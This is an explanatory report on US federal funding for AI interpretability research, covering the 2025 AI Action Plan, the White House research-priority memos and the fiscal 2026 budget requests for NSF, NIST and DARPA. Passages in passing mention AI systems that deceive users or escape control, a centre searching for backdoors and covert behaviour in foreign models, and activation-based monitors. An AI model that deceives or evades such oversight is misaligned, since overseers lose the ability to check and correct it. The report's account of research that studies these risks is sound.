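# Interpretability as a US Research Priority and the Science Budgets of 2025 and 2026

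## What is interpretability research, and how does a government priority turn into money?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain why an AI system produces a given output, by examining its internal workings or by studying its behaviour. The White House made it an official US priority in July 2025, in a policy document called the AI Action Plan, and assigned the work to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a Commerce Department centre known as CAISI. Two months earlier, the White House had asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Whether the priority is funded depends partly on what counts as interpretability, and partly on the steps between a White House policy document and a laboratory receiving money.

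AI models need explaining because nobody writes their rules. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text, and the training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts that text well. The developers cannot read the resulting model the way a programmer reads code. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memorandum from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science-policy group, repeats the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's point that developers "grow" such systems more than they "build" them.

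### What the research looks like

For example, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model finished with a line about a starving rabbit. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether the model chose "rabbit" before it began the line or only at the last moment.

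The evidence on that point is in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn those numbers into English. The researchers made three copies of the model. They froze the first and took activations from it. The second receives a single activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The third sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers. The researchers trained the second and third copies to reduce the squared distance between the original and rebuilt lists. If the third copy can recover the numbers from the text alone, the text must contain much of the information in them. On the researchers' scale, 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and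 1 is a perfect copy. Their trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the English text already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. To test whether this information affected the verse, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They then rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The rhyme changed in roughly half of the attempts, most often to "mouse" or "house". So the activation already contained information about the rabbit, and that information affected what the model wrote next. The success rate of one half also means that the English text captured only part of the mechanism, or located it in the wrong place.

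The same text contained inventions, including a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The training objective does not require the English to be true or even readable. Researchers can catch a made-up phrase by comparing it with the prompt, but a made-up reason is much harder to catch. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), lists this as the method's most important limitation. The company's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. They used this approach to explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. The translated activations pointed to a fixation on the user's supposed native language, and the researchers then found training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

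This kind of research needs people, computing power and access to a model's internals. The couplet paper has twenty authors, all at Anthropic. Its method requires training two copies of a large model, then generating hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation it reads, which Anthropic considers impractical for every token of a long transcript. Commercial chatbots don't show users their activations, but university researchers can study models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training). Anthropic released its code and several trained translators for such open models. Outsiders need the developer's consent to study the internals of the strongest closed models. A grant can pay for students and computers but cannot secure that consent, which is presumably why the Federation of American Scientists also recommended research agreements between agencies, AI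 companies and interpretability groups. Studying a model's behaviour, by contrast, takes little more than sending it questions and recording the answers.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from a long-term effort to explain neural networks completely towards safety work likely to produce results immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's monitors for models in use now draw on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not yet trust these tools as a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar shift. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, described a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems.

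Federal research plans are supposed to favour work that companies are unlikely to pay for because it brings no quick return. If the leading company teams now put less into slow work on complete explanations, the case for publicly funding that work gets stronger, provided the funder can get access to suitable models.

### Three agencies and several names

DARPA, the Pentagon's funder of high-risk research, has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers pay companies and universities to work on projects with a fixed end date. NSF is a primary source of federal support for university research outside medicine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). It mostly chooses among proposals that researchers send in.

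The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly tests AI systems. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign models. It does not list interpretability. The closest item is the search for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, where examining the systems' internals would clearly help.

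The Commerce Department announced the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Its official name is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's page doesn't give a date for the second change, but it came after 16 June 2026, because a news item there under the name CAISI discusses a Chinese model released that day. The change probably followed an executive order of late September, since the new name uses the order's vocabulary. For simplicity, this report uses CAISI, the centre's name for most of the relevant period.

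That order is Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Only the label changes, because the order defines SI using the US Code's existing definition of AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was given 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress.

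The order makes funding harder to trace. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found "Super Intelligence" and "AI" side by side on government sites. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. The button for finding SI funding on NSF's *Super Intelligence* page runs a search for "artificial intelligence". Keyword counts of grants will be wrong from October 2026 onwards unless they search for both terms. The order does not apply to spending laws, because they are statutes. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in early December that Congress would keep using "AI".

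### From a priority to a payment

When the White House wants more money to go to interpretability, the process usually begins with a memo. Each year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, and the White House science office send agencies a list of research topics to favour. The Federation of American Scientists sketched this route in its memorandum, in which a national research plan names interpretability as a strategic priority, OMB instructs agencies to align their budgets with the plan, and the agencies write their requests accordingly. The annual memo contains no money. It also tends to cover many topics, and an agency can satisfy it by using the memo's language to describe work it already does.

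The budget request comes next. Agencies propose figures, OMB raises or, more often, lowers them, and the president sends the result to Congress. OMB can remove a favoured topic's funding entirely, or keep it while sharply cutting the rest of the agency's budget. The request has no legal force, and Congress can ignore it.

In Congress, the House and Senate appropriations committees draft the spending bills. NSF and NIST share one bill with the Justice Department, NASA and the weather service, while DARPA's money comes in the defence bill. Funding for a single priority therefore depends on two bills. Different subcommittees write them under different spending limits, so an increase in one does not imply an increase in the other. The Congressional Research Service tracks the first bill in a table with columns for last year's enacted amount, the president's request, the Senate bill, the House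 bill and the final law. In the 30 April 2026 edition, the last three columns were still blank for fiscal year 2027.

Committees fund accounts, which can run to billions of dollars, and rarely give a research topic as narrow as interpretability its own line. From this stage on, the law itself usually doesn't show how much money the topic gets.

The last step is an appropriation, the law that lets an agency spend money. Both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, and Congress is often late. It then either passes a continuing resolution, which holds agencies near the previous year's funding level and normally forbids them to start new programmes, or passes nothing, and agencies without money shut down. Delays do the most harm to new programmes, which are what a new priority calls for. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law for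 NSF and NIST on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

An explanatory statement accompanies the law and sets out how the committees want agencies to use parts of each account. A topic like interpretability might be mentioned there. "No less than $10 million" sets a floor, so an agency that spends $9 million has fallen short, while "up to $10 million" sets a ceiling, so an agency that spends nothing has complied. Softer wording, such as "encourages", specifies no amount. Floors and ceilings normally divide money already in the account rather than adding to it, so when an account shrinks, a floor for one topic shifts the cut onto the others. The statement is not itself law unless Congress writes its terms into the act, but agencies generally follow it because the same committees will write next year's bill.

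The agency then draws up a spend plan, which divides the account among its programmes, and sends it to the committees. Officials have wide discretion wherever Congress set no minimum. OMB also releases appropriated money to agencies in portions and can attach conditions. The president may ask Congress to cancel money it has already granted, and may hold that money back for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. The Congressional Research Service leaves cancellations of old unspent balances out of its totals, so an agency may have less to spend than those totals suggest.

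An agency obligates money when it legally commits to spending it, for instance by signing a grant. Until then, no researcher has a claim on the money. NSF and DARPA usually have two years to obligate their research money, after which they can no longer make new awards with it. An agency short of reviewers or grant officers can run out of time.

Payment takes even longer, because a university spends first and the agency reimburses it over the life of the grant, often three to five years. Part of the money covers overheads such as buildings and administration. Some of the money Congress approved for 2026 will pay a doctoral student's stipend in 2029. If the agency terminates the grant before then, it takes back the unspent money.

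### New, redirected and relabelled money

The sum an agency announces for an interpretability programme does not show how much more research will happen, because the money may be new, redirected or relabelled. New money is added to the agency's total for this purpose. Redirected money is taken from the agency's other work. Relabelled money pays for the same work as before under a different heading.

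Suppose an agency had $100 million for computer science last year, including $4 million for interpretability. This year it announces a "$20 million interpretability programme". The announcement would read the same in all three cases below.

| Case (in $ millions) | Agency total | Interpretability work under way | Lost by other fields | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 4 | – | – |
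| New: Congress adds 16 for the programme | 116 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Redirected: the agency takes 16 from robotics | 100 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Relabelled: the agency reclassifies 16 of existing grants | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Real announcements can mix all of these. If Congress adds $5 million and the agency moves $6 million out of robotics and reclassifies another $5 million, the programme still totals $20 million, including last year's $4 million. Spending on interpretability work has grown by $11 million, of which $5 million is new money.

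A priority is partly an instruction to redirect money. The researchers who receive that money benefit, but other researchers lose funding, and their losses grow quickly when the total budget is falling. If Congress had cut the hypothetical agency's budget to $90 million while the agency ran a genuine $20 million interpretability programme, interpretability would have gained $16 million and all other fields together would have lost $26 million.

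Relabelling is the hardest of the three to detect because the boundary of interpretability research is unclear. A grant for testing how a model behaves under odd prompts could count as interpretability or as ordinary evaluation, and an agency told to show progress has a reason to call it interpretability. Budget terms can also mislead. The Congressional Research Service uses "new appropriations" to mean all the spending authority that Congress grants for a year, including sums that repeat last year's, so an agency with a flat budget still receives new appropriations. Comparing a budget with the president's request can create the same confusion. If the president asks for half of last year's sum and Congress grants the same sum as last year, the agency gets twice the request but no increase.

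## Which policy documents name interpretability, and what do they commit the government to?

Since July 2025 the White House has named interpretability in the AI Action Plan, in a budget memo for fiscal 2027 and in a national security strategy of August 2026. None of these documents provides funding. The budget memo for fiscal 2028, which agencies have been using to prepare their next budget requests, does not contain the word "interpretability". The Action Plan also called for interpretability to be a priority in a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the White House does not appear to have published.

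### The Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, after President Trump ordered it in January. The plan covers interpretability in a section of less than a page, along with AI control (keeping a system to what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail).

According to the passage, engineers know in outline how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes a system's behaviour hard to predict, which limits its use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Research breakthroughs would therefore let the United States use AI more fully in national security. The passage makes a case for using AI more, and does not mention systems that deceive their users or escape control, which worry many interpretability researchers. The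 focus on national security also helps explain why a Pentagon agency got the leading role.

The weak step in the argument is from "cannot explain" to "cannot predict". Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do. Enough testing might make an AI model predictable in the same way, and the plan's next section recommends more work on evaluations. The usual reply is that trial results apply to patients like those in the trial, whereas an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested. A correct explanation of how the model works could cover those conditions too, but current methods are far from providing one, as the mixed results of Anthropic's rhyme experiment show.

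The White House then recommended three actions:

- DARPA should lead a technology development programme on interpretability, control and robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.
- The coming Strategic Plan should give priority to fundamental advances in the same three subjects. Another page of the Action Plan makes the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) responsible for writing it.
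- The Defense Department, the Energy Department, CAISI, the Department of Homeland Security, NSF and academic partners should coordinate a "hackathon initiative", in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security weaknesses.

Only DARPA has a clearly assigned task. The hackathon has five government participants and no leader, so no single agency is accountable if it never happens. It is also closer to security testing than to research on why models behave as they do, although "transparency" could cover some of that research.

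The passage gives no sum, deadline or source of funds. The White House was more specific elsewhere in the plan. It listed funding channels agencies could use for manufacturing technology, including small-business research programmes and Title III of the Defense Production Act. It pointed to the Labor Department's discretionary funds for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and it asked CAISI to convene meetings on evaluations at least twice a year. These entries don't provide new money either, but they identify possible funding sources or set a schedule.

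The plan is also not an order, and its introduction describes the contents as "policy recommendations". Executive orders backed some other parts. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) recounts that one directed agencies to speed up permits for data centres and another set up a programme for exporting American AI. Interpretability had no order of its own. An order could not have paid for the research, but it would have required named officials to act.

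In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a comment published five days after the plan's release, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, listed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that the plan overlooked. The plan does have a heading for interpretability, so the criticism is literally wrong, but it is fairer as a description of how much the government had committed to do.

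The Wilson Center, another Washington research institute, checked the status of the plan's 103 recommendations on 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public administrative output for 7 and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on 9, and the status of the other 33 could not be publicly verified. The record was strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, such as guidance or a request for information, and weaker where the work depended on construction, appropriations or cooperation among agencies. The interpretability programme needs both money and cooperation. Because an agency could score a "partial" with an announcement alone, the counts are weak evidence of how much research is under way.

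### Two budget memos, ten months apart

The Action Plan appeared too late to affect the president's fiscal 2026 request, which had gone to Congress in May. The first annual research memo after the plan was M-25-34, for fiscal 2027, dated 23 September 2025 and signed by Russell Vought, director of OMB, and Michael Kratsios, director of OSTP. AI and quantum computing led its list of priorities, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

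Vought and Kratsios (2025), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, named four "areas of emphasis" for fundamental AI research: new architectures; techniques that need less data or perform better; "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems"; and robustness, resilience and security. The memo also covered applied AI in fusion energy, space and self-driving cars, as well as better methods of evaluating AI.

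Interpretability is mentioned in part of one clause of an eight-page memo that also covers hypersonic weapons, Alzheimer's disease, deep-sea mining and a human mission to Mars. Vought and Kratsios did not rank the areas of emphasis or assign them to particular agencies. An agency could follow the memo by working on new AI architectures without working on interpretability.

In the only mention of budget levels, near the end, Vought and Kratsios wrote that funding programmes may need reorganising "to address changes in funding levels", and that agencies should consolidate them as necessary. They did not say whether funding would rise or fall, but the call for consolidation suggests a fall. Since the administration was already seeking deep cuts at NSF, they probably meant that agencies should protect the listed topics while other work shrinks.

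Agencies normally send OMB their budget proposals around September, so many of the fiscal 2027 proposals were probably already in draft when the memo arrived.

*Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), the next memo, sets the priorities for fiscal 2028. It came out earlier in the cycle, on 21 July 2026, and is almost twice as long. Kratsios and Vought presented it as carrying out the recommendations of *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report by Kratsios. The White House called that report the first comprehensive rethinking of American science in over 80 years (*OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

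The fiscal 2028 memo no longer mentions interpretability, controllability, steerability or adversarial robustness. AI appears throughout, but as a tool for other sciences. The main AI priority is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Under the memo, agencies should fund AI models of natural phenomena, scientific datasets to train them on, and automated laboratories. A separate list of fundamental research in mathematics and computer science includes cryptography, computational complexity, statistics and optimisation, but not machine learning.

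The reason Kratsios and Vought gave is that the Genesis Mission should not crowd "subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", so agencies should favour work that industry is unlikely to do by itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability teams, and an OMB official looking for savings could conclude that the field has enough private funding. But both teams have been moving away from the slow work on complete explanations, which fits the memo's definition of foundational research fairly well because its returns are distant and hard for any one company to capture. An agency can make this argument, but for fiscal 2027 it could have just cited the word "interpretability".

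| | Fiscal 2027 memo (September 2025) | Fiscal 2028 memo (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | One of four emphases in fundamental AI research, with controllability and steerability | Not mentioned |
| Main treatment of AI | A field to study and to apply | A tool for scientific discovery |
| Sums for AI research | None | None |
| What large agencies must submit | Nothing specified | A plan for changing how they fund research, within 90 days |

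The last row lists the only firm obligation in either memo. Agencies with at least $3 billion in research funding for fiscal 2026 had to send an action plan to OSTP and OMB by 19 October 2026. The plan covers practices such as longer grants, faster small grants and prizes, and Kratsios and Vought expressly excluded budget priorities from it. Agencies choose research topics through the ordinary budget process, "as appropriate". An agency could therefore meet the requirement without mentioning interpretability or any other research topic.

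The day after the memo, the White House's senior science adviser told members of Congress that overall federal funding for scientific research was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Dropping off the list hurts a topic more when the overall budget is shrinking.

### Interpretability as a security technology

The White House did name interpretability four weeks later, in its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), released on 18 August. The previous document of that title appeared in 1995, under President Clinton (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*). Appendix A of the new strategy lists 14 areas of critical technology. "Interpretability and control" is one of the 12 subfields under "Artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy".

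The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires a strategy like this one to be sent to Congress after each National Security Strategy, but it does not fund what the strategy contains. The White House wrote that agencies "should" keep a dedicated focus on American leadership in the 14 areas, but it applied that advice to whole areas and described the subfields as illustrations. A defence agency could therefore follow the advice while spending its entire AI budget on drone swarms, another of the 12 subfields.

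OSTP and the National Security Council are to coordinate a further strategy for individual technologies, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. A strategy for AI could specify what agencies should do about interpretability, or omit it again.

The strategy and the fiscal 2028 memo are officially consistent and can be read that way. Interpretability is still listed among the technologies that matter for defence, but no longer among the topics for science budgets generally. This suits DARPA but leaves NSF, which supports computer science for its own sake, with less policy support to cite for funding it.

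### The Strategic Plan

The United States still has the Biden administration's national AI research plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy among departments, published it.

On 29 April 2025 the government asked the public how to rewrite the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The request came through Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), the office that coordinates federal computing research. Comments closed a month later, and NITRD posted 333 responses. The new plan would set the direction of federal AI research for the next three to five years, with attention to high-risk work that industry is unlikely to fund.

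No new plan seems to have come out. NITRD's page on the consultation still describes the plan in the future tense, and the 2023 update is the newest edition on the NITRD site. The only account of the new plan's progress comes from BABL AI, an AI auditing company. According to its article *U.S. Invites Public Input to Shape 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2025), a draft went to other agencies for review in October 2025, and OSTP officials expected to publish the final version in December or early January. No official source confirms this, and the expected date passed eleven months ago.

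The Action Plan's second recommendation concerns a Strategic Plan that nobody outside the government can read. It is not publicly known whether a draft exists or what it says about interpretability. The delay matters because each annual memo guides only one budget before the next memo replaces it, and interpretability was dropped from the memo within ten months. A Strategic Plan covering several years would have given agencies something to cite in July 2026, when the memo no longer included the topic.

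### What advocates had asked for

A policy fellow wrote the Federation of American Scientists memorandum as advice to the government. It does not mention the Action Plan and appears to predate it. Much like the White House, the memorandum argues that commanders and officials will not adopt systems they cannot trust, so better understanding would speed up adoption. It adds an argument about time that the White House left out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that reliable understanding of models' internals could take five to ten years, while some forecasters expected AI with general human-level abilities as early as 2027. If both were right, the government would have to choose between using powerful systems it did not understand and falling behind countries that used them.

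The Federation of American Scientists made three main requests. It asked the government to make interpretability a strategic priority and Congress to fund it. It asked agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, under which experts would attack systems meant for high-stakes use and then study the weaknesses they found. It also asked federal buyers to prefer more interpretable systems by counting a system's opacity as part of its cost.

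The table sets the details against the Action Plan.

| Request | What the Action Plan did |
|---|---|
| Name interpretability as a priority in the Strategic Plan | Recommended it; no new Strategic Plan has appeared |
| Congress appropriates research money, including for DARPA and NSF | Recommended a DARPA-led programme with NSF and CAISI, but did not ask Congress for money |
| Prizes, tax credits and advance purchase commitments for interpretability | Nothing specific to interpretability |
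| Research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups | No such agreements; the hackathon would cover some of the testing |
| Standard ways to measure how interpretable a system is | General support for the science of evaluating AI |
| Preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing | Not adopted; the plan's condition for buying language models concerns ideological bias |

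The White House adopted the parts of the memorandum that did not commit it to spending. It went further than the memorandum in one way, by naming a lead agency. The memorandum lists DARPA, NSF and CAISI only as examples of agencies that could act, and when a recommendation is addressed to several agencies, each can easily leave it to the others.

The overlap does not prove influence. The White House received more than 10,000 comments while preparing the Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and other groups asked for similar things. The bipartisan National Security Commission on AI had already recommended more federal spending on interpretability in 2021.

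The purchasing request is the most interesting of those the White House passed over, because it would have created demand for interpretability without a research budget. A serious flaw, which the Federation of American Scientists acknowledged, is that there is no accepted way to rank systems by how well people understand them. A buyer who applied the rule today would probably reward the company with the most persuasive explanations, which might be worse than having no rule because models can fluently invent reasons.

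The memorandum requests money from Congress without specifying an amount. An appropriations committee needs a number, and neither the White House nor its best-known adviser on this subject supplied one.

### What a document can do without money

Policy documents matter most in the many small decisions that officials make and no law settles. An NSF programme officer with two good proposals and money for one can choose the one that matches a White House priority. A DARPA programme manager can propose a new programme on interpretability and expect fewer questions from superiors. Neither needs a larger budget. The fiscal 2028 memo would strengthen this effect, since Kratsios and Vought want agencies to give programme officers more discretion over which problems to fund.

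Within about a week of the Action Plan's release, NSF said it would unveil new initiatives, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service (AIP, 2025). They included the next phase of a shared computing resource and new funding for NSF's AI institutes, both of which NSF was already running. Neither initiative was specifically about interpretability, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of either the plan caused.

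An agency that wants $20 million for interpretability can also cite the fiscal 2027 memo in its request to OMB, and later to the appropriations committees. When budgets fall, citing the memo helps the agency defend a programme against cuts. This protection is uneven, because OMB wrote the priorities and also sets the budget ceilings.

The Action Plan's recommendation has so far been used most clearly as authority for a new programme, AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced on 1 June 2026 and run with CAISI. DARPA's guide for university researchers, *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the recommendation in a footnote and gives the page number. The programme covers the same three subjects, and its organisers also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the plan. DARPA chooses its own topics and could have started an interpretability programme without the recommendation. But DARPA, NSF and CAISI,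 a small centre in the Commerce Department, would have been much less likely to start one together without a White House document that named all three organisations. The recommendation came with no funding, so each has to pay its share from the budget that Congress provides.

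## What did the fiscal 2026 budget request propose for the agencies named?

The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half, from the $9,060 million Congress had provided for fiscal 2025 to $3,903 million. Vought sent Congress an outline with $3.9 billion for the agency on 2 May 2025, and the detailed version, NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025), followed on 30 May. *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades* (Hiar, 2025) reported that NSF last had so small a budget in fiscal 2001.

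The proposed cut to NSF would not have reduced its total funding for AI research. Whether that would have protected interpretability depends on what NSF counts as AI research and which parts of the agency would have received the money.

### Three percentages for one cut

News reports and universities put the cut at 55%, 56% or 57% because they measured the same request against different starting points.

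| Starting point (in $ millions) | Earlier sum | Request | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Congress enacted for fiscal 2025, the same as for 2024 | 9,060 | 3,903 | 56.9% |
| Fiscal 2025 without $234 million that the president refused to release | 8,826 | 3,903 | 55.8% |
| Fiscal 2024 with visa fees, donations and other mandatory money | 9,264 | 4,144 | 55.3% |

The $234 million was for building research facilities. Congress had labelled it emergency spending, and President Trump cancelled it, saying the need was not an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Leaving that money out of the base makes the proposed cut look about a percentage point smaller, at $4.9 billion, or 55.8%, the figures in Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies*. AIP's budget tracker, *FY2026 National Science Foundation*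 (2026), keeps the $234 million in the base unless the administration succeeds in defunding the account.

The 55.3% figure comes from NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table*. It includes mandatory money, mostly H-1B work visa fees, which NSF receives without a yearly appropriation. NSF expected that income to rise, which makes the proposed cut look slightly smaller. The 56.9% figure is the best measure of what the White House asked Congress to do, because it compares one year's appropriation with the next.

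### Grants, students and computer science

The White House also proposed folding NSF's education account into its main research account, which makes the two years harder to compare. Research alone would have fallen 58.4%, from $7,177 million to $2,988 million. Research and education together would have fallen 60.8%, from $8,349 million to $3,276 million.

Two other percentages for this account are unreliable. The American Educational Research Association's *FY 2026 Budget Request Includes Deep Cuts for Federal Research Agencies* (2025) gives 54.3% because it compares the merged request with the old research money alone. The total row in NSF's *Research and Related Activities (R&RA)*, the chapter of the request on this account, gives 63.6%, which does not follow from the dollar amounts beside it.

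For a researcher, the success rate matters more than the total. Duke University's *White House Releases Full FY26 Budget Request*, a bulletin from its government relations office, reported that the share of competitive proposals NSF funds would fall from 23% to 7%. Chemistry World, the Royal Society of Chemistry's magazine, reported a fall from 26% to 7%, which matches its counts. NSF funded 9,600 of 36,700 proposals in 2024 and expected to fund 2,300 of 33,000 in 2026.

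NSF calculates one funding rate for all competitive awards, which include fellowships, equipment and conferences, and another for research grants alone. AERA took the research-grant rate from the request and reported a fall from 24% to 6%. Chemistry World describes its counts as research grants, but its higher rates suggest that they cover all competitive awards. Duke's 7% fits the rate for all competitive awards, but its 23% fits neither rate and is probably a mistake.

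The number of NSF awards would have fallen by 76%, much more than the budget, partly because NSF planned to cut spending on research infrastructure by only a third. Telescopes and polar stations cost about the same to run however many grants the agency makes. Infrastructure's share of the budget would have risen from 24% to 37%, leaving 64% less for everything else. Instalments due on grants from earlier years would probably have further reduced the money for new awards.

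By NSF's estimate, the request would have cut the number of graduate students its funding reaches from 41,500 to 12,400, and the number of postdoctoral researchers from 5,500 to 1,000.

The request would have cut the budget of NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering, the department that handles most of the agency's computing research money, from $989 million to $346 million, or 65%. Each of the directorate's five units would have taken the same 65.0% cut, including Information and Intelligent Systems, which funds much of NSF's machine-learning research. The identical cuts suggest that NSF started from a total and spread it evenly, without judging which kinds of computing research mattered more.

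### NIST and DARPA

The White House asked for $832 million for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a 28% cut from $1,157 million. NIST's laboratories would have lost less, going from $857 million to $707 million, according to a NIST budget summary (2026). The other accounts, which pay for services to manufacturers and for building work, would together have lost 58%.

Axios found no apparent mention of CAISI, then still called the AI Safety Institute, in the May outline. In a June presentation, NIST (2025) said its request put critical and emerging technologies first. Its AI plans included test facilities and ways of monitoring systems after release, which are close to CAISI's evaluation work. Interpretability would fit under one stated aim, to "improve understanding of AI systems", but so would ordinary testing.

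The fiscal 2026 request proposed cutting non-defence research by 36% and the Defense Department's research by 6%, according to Borges's *Cuts to Federal R&D Funding Undermine U.S. National Security*, a comment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A separate budget law that summer would offset the defence cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* also describes the request as a shift from civilian agencies to the military. Neither percentage is specific to DARPA, whose request is in separate volumes of the Pentagon's budget. DARPA's funding could rise or fall even with an average cut of 6% across the department.

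The White House largely spared the Defense Department, which includes DARPA, but proposed a steeper cut for NSF than for any other major science agency. DARPA relies on NSF indirectly, because many of the university researchers it hires trained with NSF funding.

### The reasons and the replies

Hiar reported that, according to the White House, $4.7 billion of cuts at NSF would mainly affect research on climate change, clean energy and "woke social, behavioral and economic sciences". The budget documents also referred to unspecified "low priority areas of science". For NIST, the White House complained of money going to a "radical climate agenda". NSF itself said that a "constrained fiscal environment" obliged it to favour work that complements private research and helps economic growth.

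NSF's own tallies are hard to reconcile with the word "mainly". Climate research across the agency would have lost $747 million, clean energy $435 million, and the social, behavioural and economic sciences $196 million. If none of these cuts overlapped, they would add up to $1.4 billion, about 27% of the total cut. Programmes meant to broaden participation in science, another of the administration's targets, would have lost $1.4 billion. Including them raises the share to 55% at most, and their figure includes support for states that win few grants, which has little to do with "woke" science.

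So at least $2.3 billion of the cut would have fallen on other things. Climate and clean energy research accounted for no more than $62 million of the $643 million that NSF proposed to cut from its computer science directorate. Unless computer science counts as a low priority, the stated reasons explain very little of the cut to that field, which includes interpretability.

NSF's other principle was to complement private research, yet AI, the field with the most private money, was among the few topics it protected. NSF may have intended to fund the AI research that companies neglect. The AI section of its request, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, does stress long-term work that near-term markets will not drive, and slow interpretability research would qualify.

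Scientific societies quickly and almost unanimously opposed the request. Sudip Parikh, chief executive of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and a former adviser to Senate Republicans, told Chemistry World that it "would end America's global scientific leadership". *FY26 President's Budget Request Slashes Funding for Science, Health, and Education*, published by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, relayed a coalition's call for Congress to reject the NSF proposal and spend more. These groups represent people who depend on federal grants, so their opposition is no surprise. Heather Wilson, a university president and former member of Congress, more specifically criticised "an inconsistency between the policy and the numbers".

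John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, pointed out that Congress had largely rejected the cuts President Trump proposed in his first term. The historical table in NSF's request shows that in each year from fiscal 2018 to 2021, the president asked for less than NSF had received the year before, and Congress gave it more. But the largest of those proposed cuts was about 12%, so they were a poor guide to how Congress would treat a 57% cut. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, correctly expected smaller cuts than the president wanted. Congress enacted $8.75 billion, though the White House then asked for about $4 billion again for fiscal 2027, according to AIP.

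### The protected AI line

In its budget fact sheet, the White House promised to maintain research funding for AI and quantum information science at key agencies. NSF requested $655.2 million for AI, 3.1% more than in fiscal 2024, and $231.2 million for quantum research, 0.4% more. Axios noted that level funding is technically a cut because prices rise. The 3.1% increase for AI over two years probably fell short of inflation.

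The request would have raised AI's share of NSF's budget from 7.0% ($635.65 million of $9,060 million) to 16.8% ($655.23 million of $3,903.15 million). Nearly all of that increase comes from the smaller total. If AI funding had stayed level, its share would still have reached 16.3%.

The directorates would have fared very differently, as the agency's summary tables show.

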